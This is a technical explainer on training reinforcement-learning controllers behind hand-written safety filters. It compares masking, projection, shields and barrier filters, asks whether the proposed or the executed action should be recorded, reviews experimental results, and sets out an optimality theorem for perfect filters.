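# Should hand-written safety overrides shape what a learned controller is trained on?

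## How an override enters the training loop

A learned controller is a program trained to choose actions for a machine, a vehicle or a game character. An override is a hand-written or verified routine that replaces the controller's output before it takes effect. Engineers pair the two in many fields. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveys 47 papers on approaches with hard guarantees, covering drones, self-driving cars, power systems, robot arms, traffic signals and small grid-world games.

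Hand-written overrides are appealing because engineers can prove things about a short routine that vetoes dangerous commands, but can prove little about the behaviour of a large neural network. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that checking the routine gets no harder as the controller behind it grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the check when they change the controller. The override and a finished controller stay separate, but a controller still in training changes in response to what happens, and a running override affects what happens.

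### Reinforcement learning in outline

Most of these controllers are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program (the learner, or agent) improves by trial and error. At each time step, the learner receives a description of the situation, the state $s$, and outputs an action $a$, such as a steering angle, a motor torque, or a move in a game. The environment then moves to a new state $s'$ and returns a number, the reward $r$. The policy, $\pi$, is the rule that turns states into actions. In current systems it is usually a neural network, and it often gives a probability for each action instead of a single choice.

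Training aims at a policy with a high return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. A reward a hundred steps away keeps about 37 percent of its value when $\gamma$ is 0.99 and almost none when $\gamma$ is 0.9.

Because the benefit of a good action may come only much later, most algorithms train a critic alongside the policy. The critic learns to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the return (total future reward) if the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its usual policy afterwards. Each update moves this estimate towards a target value, $r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$, which is the reward received plus the critic's discounted estimate for the next state and action. The policy then shifts towards actions with higher values. Where actions are continuous, as with a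 throttle, it can follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change of action raises the critic's value most.

Each step leaves a tuple $(s, a, r, s')$, and a learner without a model of its own learns about the world only from these tuples. Many algorithms keep old tuples in a replay buffer and draw on them repeatedly, which Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes as "learning from remembered transitions". Such reuse suits off-policy algorithms, which can also learn from actions the current policy did not choose. On-policy algorithms learn only from actions drawn from the current policy. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 controllers with and without overrides, using one standard algorithm of each type, Proximal Policy Optimization (on-policy) and Soft Actor-Critic (off-policy).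 At each step the on-policy algorithm also stores an estimate of the value of the state reached and the log-probability of the recorded action under the current policy. That log-probability is a poor fit for an action that came from an override, since the policy did not choose it.

The training signal is everything the update uses: recorded states and actions, rewards, target values and gradients. An override can affect any of them.

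### What makes an override non-learned

A safety filter is an override that checks every proposed action and changes those that could lead to failure. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) divides it into a fallback policy that can keep the system safe, a monitor that tests the task controller's action, and an intervention scheme that chooses the action to send when the test fails. In a non-learned override, all three parts stay fixed while the learner changes. They come from an engineer's rule, a proof, or a computation on a model of the system, and the task reward does not influence them.

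A filter that contains a neural network still counts as non-learned here, provided the current training run does not change it. It then treats the same proposed action in the same state the same way throughout training. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) list filters that rely on neural approximations of a safety estimate, with uses from walking robots to high-speed racing.

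A fixed routine has to contain knowledge that the learner lacks at the start. Krasowski and colleagues explain that hard guarantees require a model that covers all the safety-relevant behaviour of the real system, though the model may be much simpler than the system. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots and other embodied machines, adds that the filter must meet the control deadline, work from fresh estimates of the state and have a feasible alternative ready.

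From here on, the proposed action is what the learned policy outputs, and the executed action is what reaches the environment after the override has acted. The two are usually the same, at least late in a successful training run.

### Why blocking the next failure comes too late

An override that blocked only actions that cause a failure in the very next step would let a car accelerate towards a wall until braking could no longer prevent a crash. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which still satisfies the constraint "do not hit the wall" even though a crash is certain. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats this gap between present and future violations as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control.

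The gap has an exact size in simple cases. Let $d$ be the distance to the wall and $v$ the speed towards it, in units that make the strongest possible deceleration equal to 1. Stopping from speed $v$ takes a distance of $v^2/2$. The car can therefore avoid the wall exactly when

$$v \le \sqrt{2d}.$$

At a distance of 8 from the wall, the highest safe speed is 4, and at a distance of 2 it is 2. A car at distance 2 with speed 3 needs 4.5 units of road to stop, so it will hit the wall whatever action it takes.

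The safe set is the set of states from which some sequence of actions avoids failure forever. Oh and colleagues call an action safe if every possible next state is also in the safe set, so a safe action always leaves another safe action to take. Terminology varies between papers. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026), for instance, uses "safe set" for the larger set of states that currently break no constraint.

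Finding the full safe set takes a lot of computation. The classical method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, computes a value for every point on a grid over the state space, and Kim and colleagues call reachability analysis computationally prohibitive for high-dimensional nonlinear systems in real time. Practical filters therefore use a smaller region that engineers can verify. As long as the model holds, a verified check never passes an unsafe action, but it may reject a safe one. A filter that changes few safe actions is permissive, and a perfect filter changes none. Permissiveness matters more for learning than for safety, because every needless correction removes an option from the learner's experience.

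### Kinds of override

The literature names some overrides, such as masking, switching and projection, for what they output, and others, such as shields, barrier filters and predictive filters, for how engineers build them or test for safety. The names therefore overlap. A barrier filter is usually also a projection, and a shield may be a mask or a replacement. The output matters more to the learner because it determines which action is executed.

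Action masking takes in the state and puts out a set of permitted actions, before the policy has chosen. With a finite list of actions the mask sets the probability of each forbidden action to zero and scales up the rest:

$$\pi_m(a \mid s) = \frac{\varphi(s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{b}\varphi(s,b)\,\pi(b \mid s)},$$

where the safety check $\varphi$ is 1 for an action that passes and 0 otherwise. If the policy gives three actions the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the mask rules out the first, the others rise to 0.6 and 0.4. Masking needs a verdict on all the actions at once, which is cheap for a board game and hard for a steering angle. Krasowski and colleagues warn that a mask which can verify only one or a few actions leaves the learner with nothing to explore.

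A simplex override takes in the state and the controller's command and outputs either that command or a backup controller's action. The F-16's ground-collision system is a simplex override in service, with a human pilot in place of the learned controller. Hobbs and colleagues recount that in May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn of nearly nine g over Arizona, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. When it intervenes, it always performs this manoeuvre, so the executed action doesn't depend on what the pilot commanded. Some simplex designs also keep control until a release condition is met, so a learner can lose several steps of control after a single rejected proposal.

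Projection keeps as much of the proposal as safety allows. It takes in the same two inputs and returns the nearest action that passes the check:

$$a_{\text{exec}} = \arg\min_{\hat a}\ \lVert a_{\text{prop}} - \hat a \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \varphi(s,\hat a) = 1.$$

Projection leaves a safe action unchanged and replaces an unsafe one with the nearest safe action, which lies on the edge of the permitted region. Krasowski and colleagues note that, as a result, the learner tries actions on that edge far more often than those inside it.

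*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to compute an override, called a shield, from a formal specification and a coarse model of the environment. The specification is written in temporal logic, a language for statements about what must hold always or in the next step. The algorithm treats the specification and model as a game between the controller and a hostile environment, and finds the states from which the controller can always avoid violating the specification. One example is a water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, the outflow is between 0 and 1 litre a second, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield keeps the valve from being opened when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would add 6 litres and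 the specification requires the level to stay below 100. A shield can go before the learner, where it provides a list of safe actions, or after it, where it corrects unsafe choices.

A barrier function $h(s)$ is positive inside a region that engineers have shown to be safe and zero on its edge. The filter limits how fast $h$ may fall, using a condition of the form $\dot h \ge -\alpha h$. For example, if $h$ is the distance to a wall in metres, the controller sets the speed directly and $\alpha$ is 0.5 per second, the filter caps the approach speed at 5 metres per second from 10 metres away and 0.5 metres per second from 1 metre away. For many mechanical systems, a computer can find the nearest action that meets such a condition at every control step by solving a small optimisation problem. Finding $h$ is the difficult part. A barrier filter can start adjusting actions well away from the edge,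 whereas a simplex switch leaves the controller alone until it is nearly too late.

*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) explains that predictive filters avoid the search for a large verified region by planning a short way ahead at every step. One form looks for the action closest to the learned controller's proposal that can start a plan staying within the constraints and ending in a small region known to be safe, such as standing still. Another form, Model Predictive Shielding, simulates the learned controller for one control interval and a backup controller after that. If the whole simulated path is acceptable, the proposal goes ahead, and otherwise the backup takes over. Kim and colleagues identify a weakness in both this method and barrier filters built on a backup controller. Both test whether the backup could keep the system safe, so a poor backup may fail the test even when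 the learned controller would have stayed safe.

### Five points of contact

A small example shows where these routines affect the training signal. A vehicle proposes a speed from 0 to 10. Executed speeds up to 3 earn a reward equal to the speed, and anything faster crashes and earns −100. A safety filter lowers every proposal above 3 to 3. Each trial is a single decision, so reward and return are the same, and the safe set needs no calculation. The filter is a projection because 3 is the nearest safe speed to any unsafe proposal, and it is perfect because it leaves safe proposals unchanged. The best possible behaviour is to drive at 3, which earns 3.

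When an untrained policy proposes speeds uniformly at random, seven in ten proposals exceed the limit. The filter alone raises the policy's average reward from −69.55 to 2.55, which is close to the best attainable.

Suppose now that the policy proposes 8. The override can stand in five relations to what the learner takes from the event.

| Relation of the override to training | Recorded action | Recorded reward | Further signal |
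|---|---|---|---|
| Absent until deployment | 8 | −100 | none |
| Changes only which states the learner visits | 8 | 3 | none |
| Changes the recorded action | 3 | 3 | none |
| Changes the reward | 8 | 3 minus a penalty | none |
| Supplies a label or loss term | 8 | 3 | "3 was the right answer" |

In the first case, the learner trains without protection, normally in a simulator where crashes do no damage, and the override is added only afterwards. Krasowski and colleagues list one predictive filter, by Bastani, under the heading "deployment only". Such an override cannot distort learning, but it can still disturb the finished controller, which now works in conditions it never trained in. Oh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a controller designed without regard to its filter kept proposing unsafe actions and triggered rapid, repeated corrections.

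The second relation needs no change to the learning code. The filter runs, the world responds to the executed action, and the learner records its own proposed action with the resulting reward and next state. Oh and colleagues formalise this as a filtered environment, which treats the filter as part of the environment. If $\phi(s,a)$ is the action that the filter lets through when the learner proposes $a$ in state $s$, the filtered environment gives the reward $r(s,\phi(s,a))$ and moves to the next state just as the original would after $\phi(s,a)$. The filter then acts as a physical constraint on the learner, like a motor's maximum speed. It still changes the training data, because no tuple shows what would have happened if a blocked action had been executed.

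Recording the executed action instead takes a one-word change in the code, but it changes what the learner learns about the number 8. The right action to credit depends on the algorithm and on what the critic is meant to estimate.

A correction penalty is a deduction from the reward when the override acts. It can be fixed or grow with the size of the correction. In the example, a fixed penalty of 1 lowers the recorded reward from 3 to 2. A penalty of 0.5 per unit of correction lowers it to 0.5, because the filter changed the speed by 5. Hamilton and colleagues deducted 1 for each intervention in a pendulum task, where a perfect step earns 5, but only 0.001 in a spacecraft-docking task. The engineer has to judge how bad it is to need correcting when setting the penalty, because the safety proof does not determine its size.

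In the fifth relation, the training code uses the safe action that the override has already computed. It can treat that action as a label for the policy to imitate, or add the squared gap between proposal and correction, here $(8-3)^2 = 25$, to the loss. Hamilton and colleagues describe another variant, which they planned but did not test. When the override steps in, the learner receives two tuples: the backup action with its real outcome, and the unsafe proposal with an estimate of the reward and next state it would have produced. In the speed example, the second tuple would pair the proposed 8 with a reward of −100, without a crash having to occur. Masks can also enter the training loop. In value-based learning with a mask, the target value uses the best next action among only the permitted ones, so the safety check affects what the critic learns.

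These relations can be combined freely. For example, Krasowski and colleagues include a scheme that stores both the proposed action with a penalty and the executed action with its true reward. A paper that reports only training "with a safety filter" therefore leaves out much of what a reader needs to predict the result.

It also matters whether the override stays in place permanently after training or the controller has to work alone. Suppose two policies trained behind the speed filter, one that always proposes 8 and one that always proposes 3. Both earn 3 on every trial while the filter is in place, so no performance test can distinguish them. If the filter is removed, the second policy still earns 3, but the first crashes every time. The first policy shows dependence, meaning it behaves safely and well only while the override is active. Hamilton and colleagues therefore tested all their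 controllers with and without the override.

In practice, the two cases are not always distinct. The F-16 system is a permanent part of the aircraft, but it is designed not to activate during landings, during aerial refuelling or after a supporting subsystem fails, and the pilot can turn it off. A controller trained behind such an override would face both cases in a single flight.

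## Which action the learner is credited with

When an override changes the learner's action, that time step has two actions, the one the learner chose and the one that was executed, but only one reward and one next state. The reward and next state always come from the executed action, because only that action reached the environment. The engineer has to decide which action to store with them.

### Three records of one step

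In the speed example, the vehicle proposes 8 but the filter lets only 3 through. The learner can store the proposed action as $(s, 8, 3, s')$, the executed action as $(s, 3, 3, s')$, or both tuples. The third entry in each is the reward. Krasowski and colleagues list 13 general-purpose methods that replace or project actions. Eleven store the proposed action, six of them with a correction penalty. The other two store the executed action. One of these is the shielding method of Alshiekh and colleagues, who also suggest storing both tuples.

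The choice changes what the critic's numbers mean. A critic trained on proposed actions estimates the return from proposing $a$ while the override is in place; call this $Q_{\text{prop}}(s,a)$. A critic trained on executed actions estimates the return when $a$ itself takes effect and the override stays active from the next step on; call this $Q_{\text{exec}}(s,a)$. If $\phi(s,a)$ is again the action that the filter lets through, the two quantities are related by

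$$Q_{\text{prop}}(s,a) = Q_{\text{exec}}(s,\phi(s,a)).$$

The two values agree for any action that the filter leaves alone, since $\phi(s,a)=a$, and differ only for actions that the filter would change. In the speed example, $Q_{\text{prop}}(s,8)$ is 3 because proposing 8 leads to driving at 3. $Q_{\text{exec}}(s,8)$ is −100 because actually driving at 8 means a crash, but the learner never collects that data point because the filter prevents it.

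A learner that stores proposals will therefore learn that proposed speeds from 0 to 3 earn rewards of 0 to 3 and that every proposal from 3 to 10 earns 3, so it has no reason to prefer 3 to 8. A learner that stores executed actions gets correct values from 0 to 3 and no data above 3. Its network still estimates a value for 8, but only by extrapolating from the safe speeds. If that estimate is too high, the policy keeps proposing 8, the learner keeps storing 3, and no data corrects the estimate.

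A critic can use both tuples together because a filter normally passes its own corrections. Had the learner proposed 3, the filter would have left it alone, and the same reward and next state would have followed. The tuple $(s,3,3,s')$ is therefore accurate whether 3 is treated as the proposed action or the executed one, so one corrected step gives $Q_{\text{prop}}$ two valid samples. The learner finds out about 3 even if it never proposes it. The values of 3 and 8 remain tied, and Krasowski and colleagues break the tie by subtracting a penalty from the reward in the tuple that holds the proposed action.

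The tie is a product of projection. Suppose the override instead replaces an unsafe proposal with a safe speed picked uniformly at random from 0 to 3. Proposing 8 now earns 1.5 on average, and proposing 3 still earns 3. In an appendix, Krasowski and colleagues give the general form. If the override draws its replacement $\tilde a$ with probability $\pi_r(\tilde a \mid s)$, every unsafe proposal in state $s$ has the expected reward

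$$r_r(s) = \sum_{\tilde a} \pi_r(\tilde a \mid s)\, r(s,\tilde a),$$

and the probabilities of the next states average in the same way. A learner that stores its proposals can discover that unsafe ones pay badly, even without a penalty. A learner that stores executed actions cannot, because it records that 1.2 earned 1.2 and 2.7 earned 2.7, and nothing in those tuples connects the two speeds with having proposed 8.

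### Why on-policy learning needs the proposed action

The critic in a typical on-policy algorithm takes no action as input. It estimates $V(s)$, the expected return from state $s$ under the current policy. After each step the algorithm computes the advantage $A$, the amount by which the return exceeded that estimate, and makes the recorded action more likely if $A$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. In symbols, the direction of improvement is

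$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[A(s,a)\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\big].$$

The factor $\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)$, called the score, is the direction to move the policy's parameters to make $a$ more likely. The subscript $a \sim \pi$ means that the average is over actions sampled from the policy, a condition that an executed action doesn't meet if it came from an override.

The speed example shows how much damage this can do. Suppose the policy draws its proposals from a normal distribution with mean $\mu = 8$ and standard deviation $\sigma = 1$. The score for the mean, given an action $a$, is $(a-\mu)/\sigma^2$. Almost all proposals are above 3, so the filter changes them to 3. If the learner stores the executed action, the score for each of these is $(3-8)/1 = -5$.

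The policy then moves only when the critic is wrong, and the sign of the critic's error sets the direction. If $V(s)$ starts at 0, the return of 3 gives an advantage of +3. The product of advantage and score is −15, so the mean falls towards 3, which happens to be the right direction. If $V(s)$ has overshot to 5, the advantage is −2 and the product is +10, so the mean climbs further away from the safe speeds. If $V(s)$ is correct, the advantage is 0 and the mean stays where it is.

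Crediting the proposed action avoids this problem. The policy proposes 9 about as often as 7, the scores are +1 and −1, and both proposals earn 3. Any error in the critic's estimate $V(s)$ is multiplied by the score, and for any policy the expected score over its own draws is zero. The error therefore adds noise to the update but does not bias it. In this example the policy does not change on average, which is correct because proposing 7 and proposing 9 have the same outcome.

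The usual remedy for data from another source is to weight each tuple by how likely the policy was to produce it. That also fails here, because projection moves all the probability of unsafe speeds to the single speed 3, while a normal distribution gives any single speed a probability of zero. Correct weights would therefore discard the overridden steps.

Proximal Policy Optimization, the on-policy algorithm in most of these experiments, has a safeguard that limits the harm but does not remove it. It divides each recorded action's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one, and a tuple stops contributing to the update once this ratio passes a set limit in the favoured direction. Krasowski and colleagues set the limit at 10 percent for one of their tasks. The mean has to move by about 0.1 to change the probability of a recorded proposal of 9 by that much, but a move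 of 0.02 is enough for a recorded action of 3, which is five standard deviations from the mean. Tuples with executed actions therefore drop out of the update almost at once, but the direction of the small step they cause still depends on the critic's error.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, trained controllers for a small quadrotor drone behind a predictive filter. They state that an on-policy algorithm must store the proposed action, paired with the next state and reward that the filtered action produced. In effect, the algorithm then learns in the filtered environment of Oh and colleagues. For off-policy algorithms, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues allow storing either the proposed or the executed action, and they describe the executed action as coming from an expert. But the filter is designed for safety, not for the task, so its actions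 can be safe but poor for the task, as emergency stops often are. An off-policy critic can still learn from such actions because it evaluates them rather than imitating them.

### Masks and the missing half of a mask

When a mask is applied to a finite list of actions, the proposed action and the executed action are the same, so there is only one action to credit. Training can still go wrong if the learner applies the mask when it samples an action but not when it computes the gradient.

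In the earlier masking example, ruling out the first action changed the probabilities from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0, 0.6 and 0.4. The network produces these probabilities from three raw outputs, or logits, one per action. The score for a logit is 1 minus the action's probability if the policy chose that action, and the negative of that probability otherwise. If the advantage is +1 whichever action the policy takes, as it might be early in training when the critic underestimates everything, a correct update should leave the policy unchanged on average.

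| Logit | Average push, masked probabilities in the gradient | Average push, unmasked probabilities in the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 (forbidden) | 0 | −0.5 |
| Action 2 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Action 3 | 0 | +0.2 |

With the mask in both places, the pushes cancel. With the mask only in the sampling, the learner lowers the forbidden action's probability although it has no evidence about that action. When the critic overestimates and the advantage is −1, every push reverses, and the learner raises the forbidden action's probability. This error stays hidden while the mask is on, because the learner can't take that action. As with the recorded speed of 3, the mismatch turns the critic's errors into a systematic push. If the critic's estimate for the state is exact, the advantages average to zero and both versions give the same expected update.

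*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) shows that the fully masked version gives a valid policy gradient. The paper treats the mask as a differentiable, state-dependent function within the calculation of the action probabilities, so the learner samples from the same masked policy that it differentiates. The experiments compare masking with the common alternative of giving the learner a negative reward each time it chooses an invalid action. Masking continued to work as the number of invalid actions grew, but the negative reward did not scale, and learners trained with it sometimes struggled to find even their first positive reward. Agents trained with the mask still behaved usefully without it. This setting is easier than robotics because, as Krasowski and colleagues point out, the analysis assumes that the exact set of permitted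 actions is known, which is typical only of games and grid worlds.

With continuous actions, the action the policy proposes and the action executed can differ even under a mask. Krasowski and colleagues propose a continuous mask that shrinks the whole range of actions to fit the safe range. If proposals run from −10 to 10 and only −3 to 3 is safe, a proposal of 8 becomes 2.4, and a proposal of 2, which was already safe, becomes 0.6. The mask changes every action except the midpoint, by a factor that varies from state to state. They warn that storing the transformed action makes learning inconsistent, so the learner should store the policy's original output.

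### What off-policy learners gain and lose with each record

An off-policy critic takes as input an action that the policy need not have chosen, so it can be either $Q_{\text{prop}}$ or $Q_{\text{exec}}$, as long as the rest of the update uses the same definition. Mistakes are easiest to make in the target value, because its next action normally comes from the policy before any override is applied.

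For $Q_{\text{prop}}$ an unfiltered next action is correct. For $Q_{\text{exec}}$ it can do serious harm. Let the vehicle now make the same decision again and again, with a discount factor of 0.9. Driving at 3 forever is worth $3/(1-0.9) = 30$. The policy still proposes 8, and the critic, which has data only up to 3, extends the upward trend and values 8 at 5 more than it values 3. With an unfiltered next action, the critic settles where

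$$Q(3) = 3 + 0.9\,\big(Q(3) + 5\big),$$

which gives 75. A guess that was 5 too high about an action that never occurs has raised the value of an action that occurs all the time by 45. If the update first passes the next proposal through the filter, the equation becomes $Q(3) = 3 + 0.9\,Q(3)$ and the critic settles at 30. The cost is computation, because the learner has to run the filter again for every remembered transition that it uses.

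Gros, Zanon and Bemporad reached a matching conclusion for projection in 2020. According to Krasowski and colleagues' summary, Q-learning needs no change when the learner stores the proposed action.

Records of executed actions remain true when the override changes, which matters over a long project. Suppose better brakes let the engineers raise the speed limit from 3 to 4. An old tuple that pairs a proposal of 8 with a reward of 3 is now wrong, because proposing 8 would lead to driving at 4, but a tuple that pairs an executed 3 with a reward of 3 is still right. Recording executed actions also helps when the override has a memory. A simplex override that keeps control until a release condition is met may respond to the same proposal in the same state in two ways, depending on whether it has already taken over. Unless the state description includes that information, stored proposals contradict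 one another. With the executed action in the tuple, at least the immediate reward and the next state follow from what the tuple contains, although later rewards still depend on whether the override is in control.

### A critic on executed actions and a policy on proposals

Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, store both the proposed and the filtered action and use them in different parts of the update. They build the filter from 10,000 transitions collected by applying random actions to the system. They describe each state by its original coordinates plus 32 further features, chosen so that a linear model predicts the next features reasonably well; this is the Koopman approach of the title. Because the model and the barrier function are linear in these features, the safety condition becomes a linear limit on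 the action, and the filter projects proposed actions onto it. A safety margin covers 95 percent of the prediction errors on 2,000 held-out transitions. If no available action satisfies the condition, the filter relaxes it with a large penalty, and safety is not guaranteed for that step.

The learner is Soft Actor-Critic. At each update the critic moves its estimate for the executed action towards a target of the form

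$$y = r + \gamma\,\big[\,Q\big(s', \phi(s',a'_{\text{prop}})\big) - \alpha \log \pi(a'_{\text{prop}} \mid s')\,\big],$$

leaving out the second critic that the algorithm uses to guard against overestimates. The value term uses the filtered next action, which prevents the inflation from 30 to 75. The last term is the algorithm's bonus for staying unpredictable, with weight $\alpha$. It uses the unfiltered proposal because the policy assigns a probability density to what it proposed and none to what the filter made of it. With 256 remembered transitions per update, the learner also has to compute 256 filtered next actions each time.

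Kushwaha and Biron use a short proposition to justify crediting the executed action. They argue that this action produced the next state in the tuple, so a critic trained on the proposal is "generally off-transition", meaning that it pairs an action with the consequence of a different one. This is right for a critic meant to describe the bare physical system, but not for one that describes the filtered environment. There, the proposal caused the next state through the filter, and a fixed filter will respond the same way next time. The proposition therefore establishes which quantity a critic learns from each record, but not that one quantity is better to learn.

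The policy update in this method is harder to defend on the same grounds. It scores the unfiltered proposal with $Q_{\text{exec}}$, the critic that has seen only executed actions. In the single-decision speed example, a critic that extends the trend from the safe speeds values 8 at about 8 and pushes the policy towards still higher speeds. A second term in the policy's objective holds it back by subtracting the squared amount by which the proposal breaks the safety condition. With a weight of 1, as in the paper, the policy maximises

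$$v - (v-3)^2 \quad \text{for } v > 3,$$

and the maximum lies at 3.5. The policy settles slightly beyond the limit and relies on the filter for the last half unit. The outcome depends on the weight, and also on how the critic happens to extrapolate, which no data from the filtered system can correct.

The method performed well in tests where its filter worked. On a simulated cart that balances a pole and must stay within 0.2 metres of the centre, the controller never left the permitted range in the final tests, over three training runs. It scored 88.6, against 88.5 for unfiltered Soft Actor-Critic, which was out of range 23 percent of the time. In a second task, where the cart follows a reference path, the filter intervened on only about 0.02 percent of steps by the end of training. The proposed and executed actions were therefore almost always the same, so which one was recorded hardly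 affected the late stages. All the comparison methods ran without a filter, so the experiments test the method as a whole and cannot isolate the effect of training the critic on executed actions.

Which action the learner is credited with matters most when the filter acts constantly, and the method did badly in that case. In one run on a simulated two-legged walker with a tighter safety condition, the filter overrode 85 percent of steps. The return was about 26, compared with about 2,600 at the standard setting, and Kushwaha and Biron attribute the collapse to the filter dominating the policy's updates. On a running robot, the return fell by 70 percent relative to unfiltered training, although the filter was mostly ineffective. They blame the penalty term in the policy's objective, which kept discouraging fast motion when the filter was changing very little.

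This advice to train the critic on executed actions may seem to contradict the rule of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues that on-policy algorithms must store proposals. The two apply to different parts of the learner. The on-policy critic $V(s)$ has no action input, so the question of which action to train it on never arises, and the stored action serves only to compute the score. A designer can even combine them in one algorithm, by computing the score from the proposal and the value from the executed action:

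$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[\,Q_{\text{exec}}\big(s,\phi(s,a)\big)\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\,\big].$$

Since $Q_{\text{exec}}(s,\phi(s,a))$ equals $Q_{\text{prop}}(s,a)$, this is the ordinary policy gradient for the filtered environment, and computing it never requires the critic's value for an action without data. The conflict arises only when a policy follows the critic's gradient at its own unfiltered proposals, as the Koopman method does.

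### What happened when researchers varied the record

The most direct evidence comes from Krasowski and colleagues. They trained five algorithms on two tasks, balancing a pendulum and holding a simulated quadrotor steady in a vertical plane against random disturbances, with ten training runs for each combination. All the overrides used the same precomputed set of safe states. The replacement method chose its safe actions at random. Two of the algorithms were on-policy: Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) with continuous actions and PPO with discrete actions. The other three were off-policy: Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), the related continuous-control method TD3, and DQN, which learns values for a short list of actions.

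The table gives the mean reward of the finished quadrotor controllers with the override still active. Values closer to zero are better.

| Algorithm | Replacement, proposed action stored | Replacement, executed action stored | Projection, proposed action stored | Projection, executed action stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.39 | −0.43 | −0.31 | −0.44 |
| PPO, discrete | −0.13 | −0.42 | −0.34 | −0.44 |
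| TD3 | −0.19 | −0.18 | −0.25 | −0.21 |
| DQN | −0.05 | −0.07 | −0.09 | −0.06 |
| SAC | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.20 | −0.19 |

Storing the executed action made PPO worse in all four comparisons, most clearly for discrete actions under replacement. Discrete PPO under replacement needed correction on 2 percent of steps after training on proposed actions and on 82 percent after training on executed ones. For continuous PPO the figures were 23 and 86 percent. The policies trained on executed actions had not learned to propose safe ones, as expected when the direction of the update depends on the critic's error. On the easier pendulum, storing executed actions made discrete PPO worse under projection (−0.52 against −0.15, with large differences between runs) but not under replacement, where the result was −0.09 either way.

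The choice of which action to record made little difference for the off-policy algorithms. The largest gap in the table, 0.04 for TD3 under projection, is smaller than the spread between runs. All three algorithms did slightly better with executed actions under projection, but neither choice was consistently better under replacement.

The type of override affected how often the filter corrected SAC more than the choice of stored action did. With proposals stored, the filter corrected 52 percent of SAC's steps under projection and 5 percent under random replacement. Part of the reason may be that, by the averaging formula, an unsafe proposal under random replacement leads to a random and usually mediocre result, whereas projection substitutes the nearest safe action and leaves the learner little reason to change. This cannot be the full explanation, because the gap was similar with executed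 actions stored, at 49 against 5 percent. Random replacements also give the learner samples from across the safe range rather than mostly from its edge.

Masking, with the policy's own output stored, had mixed results on the quadrotor. It gave TD3 its best score of any variant, −0.16, but left continuous PPO at −0.43. Averaged over the five algorithms, replacement did better than both masking and projection. Krasowski and colleagues did not test recording the executed action with a fixed backup controller, because the backup chooses from a continuous range. Its action may not be on a discrete learner's list, so the learner would have no entry to update.

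Krasowski and colleagues conclude from the training curves, averaged over all five algorithms, that storing executed actions helps under projection and hurts under replacement. They suggest that replacement moves the action further than projection does, so the stored action is less likely to have come from the policy. The scores of the finished quadrotor controllers support the projection finding only for the off-policy algorithms, since both versions of PPO did worse with executed actions under projection too. They advise storing the proposal with a correction penalty where possible, and storing executed actions only with off-policy methods. This advice fits the scores better than the averaged result does.

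## When training under an override still reaches the best safe behaviour

A controller trained behind a safety filter can eventually earn as much reward as the best policy that never fails, provided the filter blocks every unsafe action and no safe one. Oh and colleagues prove this in a paper published in July 2026 in the conference proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Many engineers expect such a controller to end up worse at its task, because the filter stops it from trying things. The proof does not establish how long the learning takes.

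### The problem and the perfect filter

The proof starts from a safety-critical decision process. This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a set of failure states $\mathcal F$ that the system must never enter. A margin $g(s)$, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a small clearance, is negative exactly in those states. The learner's task is

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr\big[s_t \notin \mathcal F \text{ for all } t\big] = 1.$$

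The more common constrained formulation lets the learner crash now and then, as long as the expected penalty for failures stays within a limit. Here the probability of never failing must be exactly 1, which affects which policy counts as best. Suppose that driving at 4 in the speed example earned 4 and caused a crash only once in a thousand trials. The average reward would be about 3.9, well above the 3 earned at the fastest completely safe speed, but the constraint would still rule it out. The theorem compares filtered learning with the best policy that never fails, so it does not count the forgone reward as a loss.

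Let $\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ be the set of safe actions in state $s$. Oh and colleagues call a filter $\phi$ perfect if it meets two conditions in every state of the safe set:

$$\phi(s,a) \in \mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s) \ \text{ for every action } a, \qquad \phi(s,a) = a \ \text{ for every } a \in \mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s).$$

The definition does not specify which safe action replaces an unsafe one. Projection and backup manoeuvres both qualify, provided that safe proposals pass through unchanged. A simplex override that keeps control for several steps after a rejection does not qualify, because it overrules safe proposals during those steps.

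### The theorem and why it holds

The theorem has three parts, all about learning in the filtered environment.

- **Safe learning:** the system stays in the safe set throughout training, whatever the algorithm and however bad its proposals.
- **Convergence:** an algorithm with a convergence proof for ordinary decision processes also converges in the filtered environment.
- **Optimality:** if a policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in the filtered environment, then the same policy run through the same filter is safe and comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy in the original problem.

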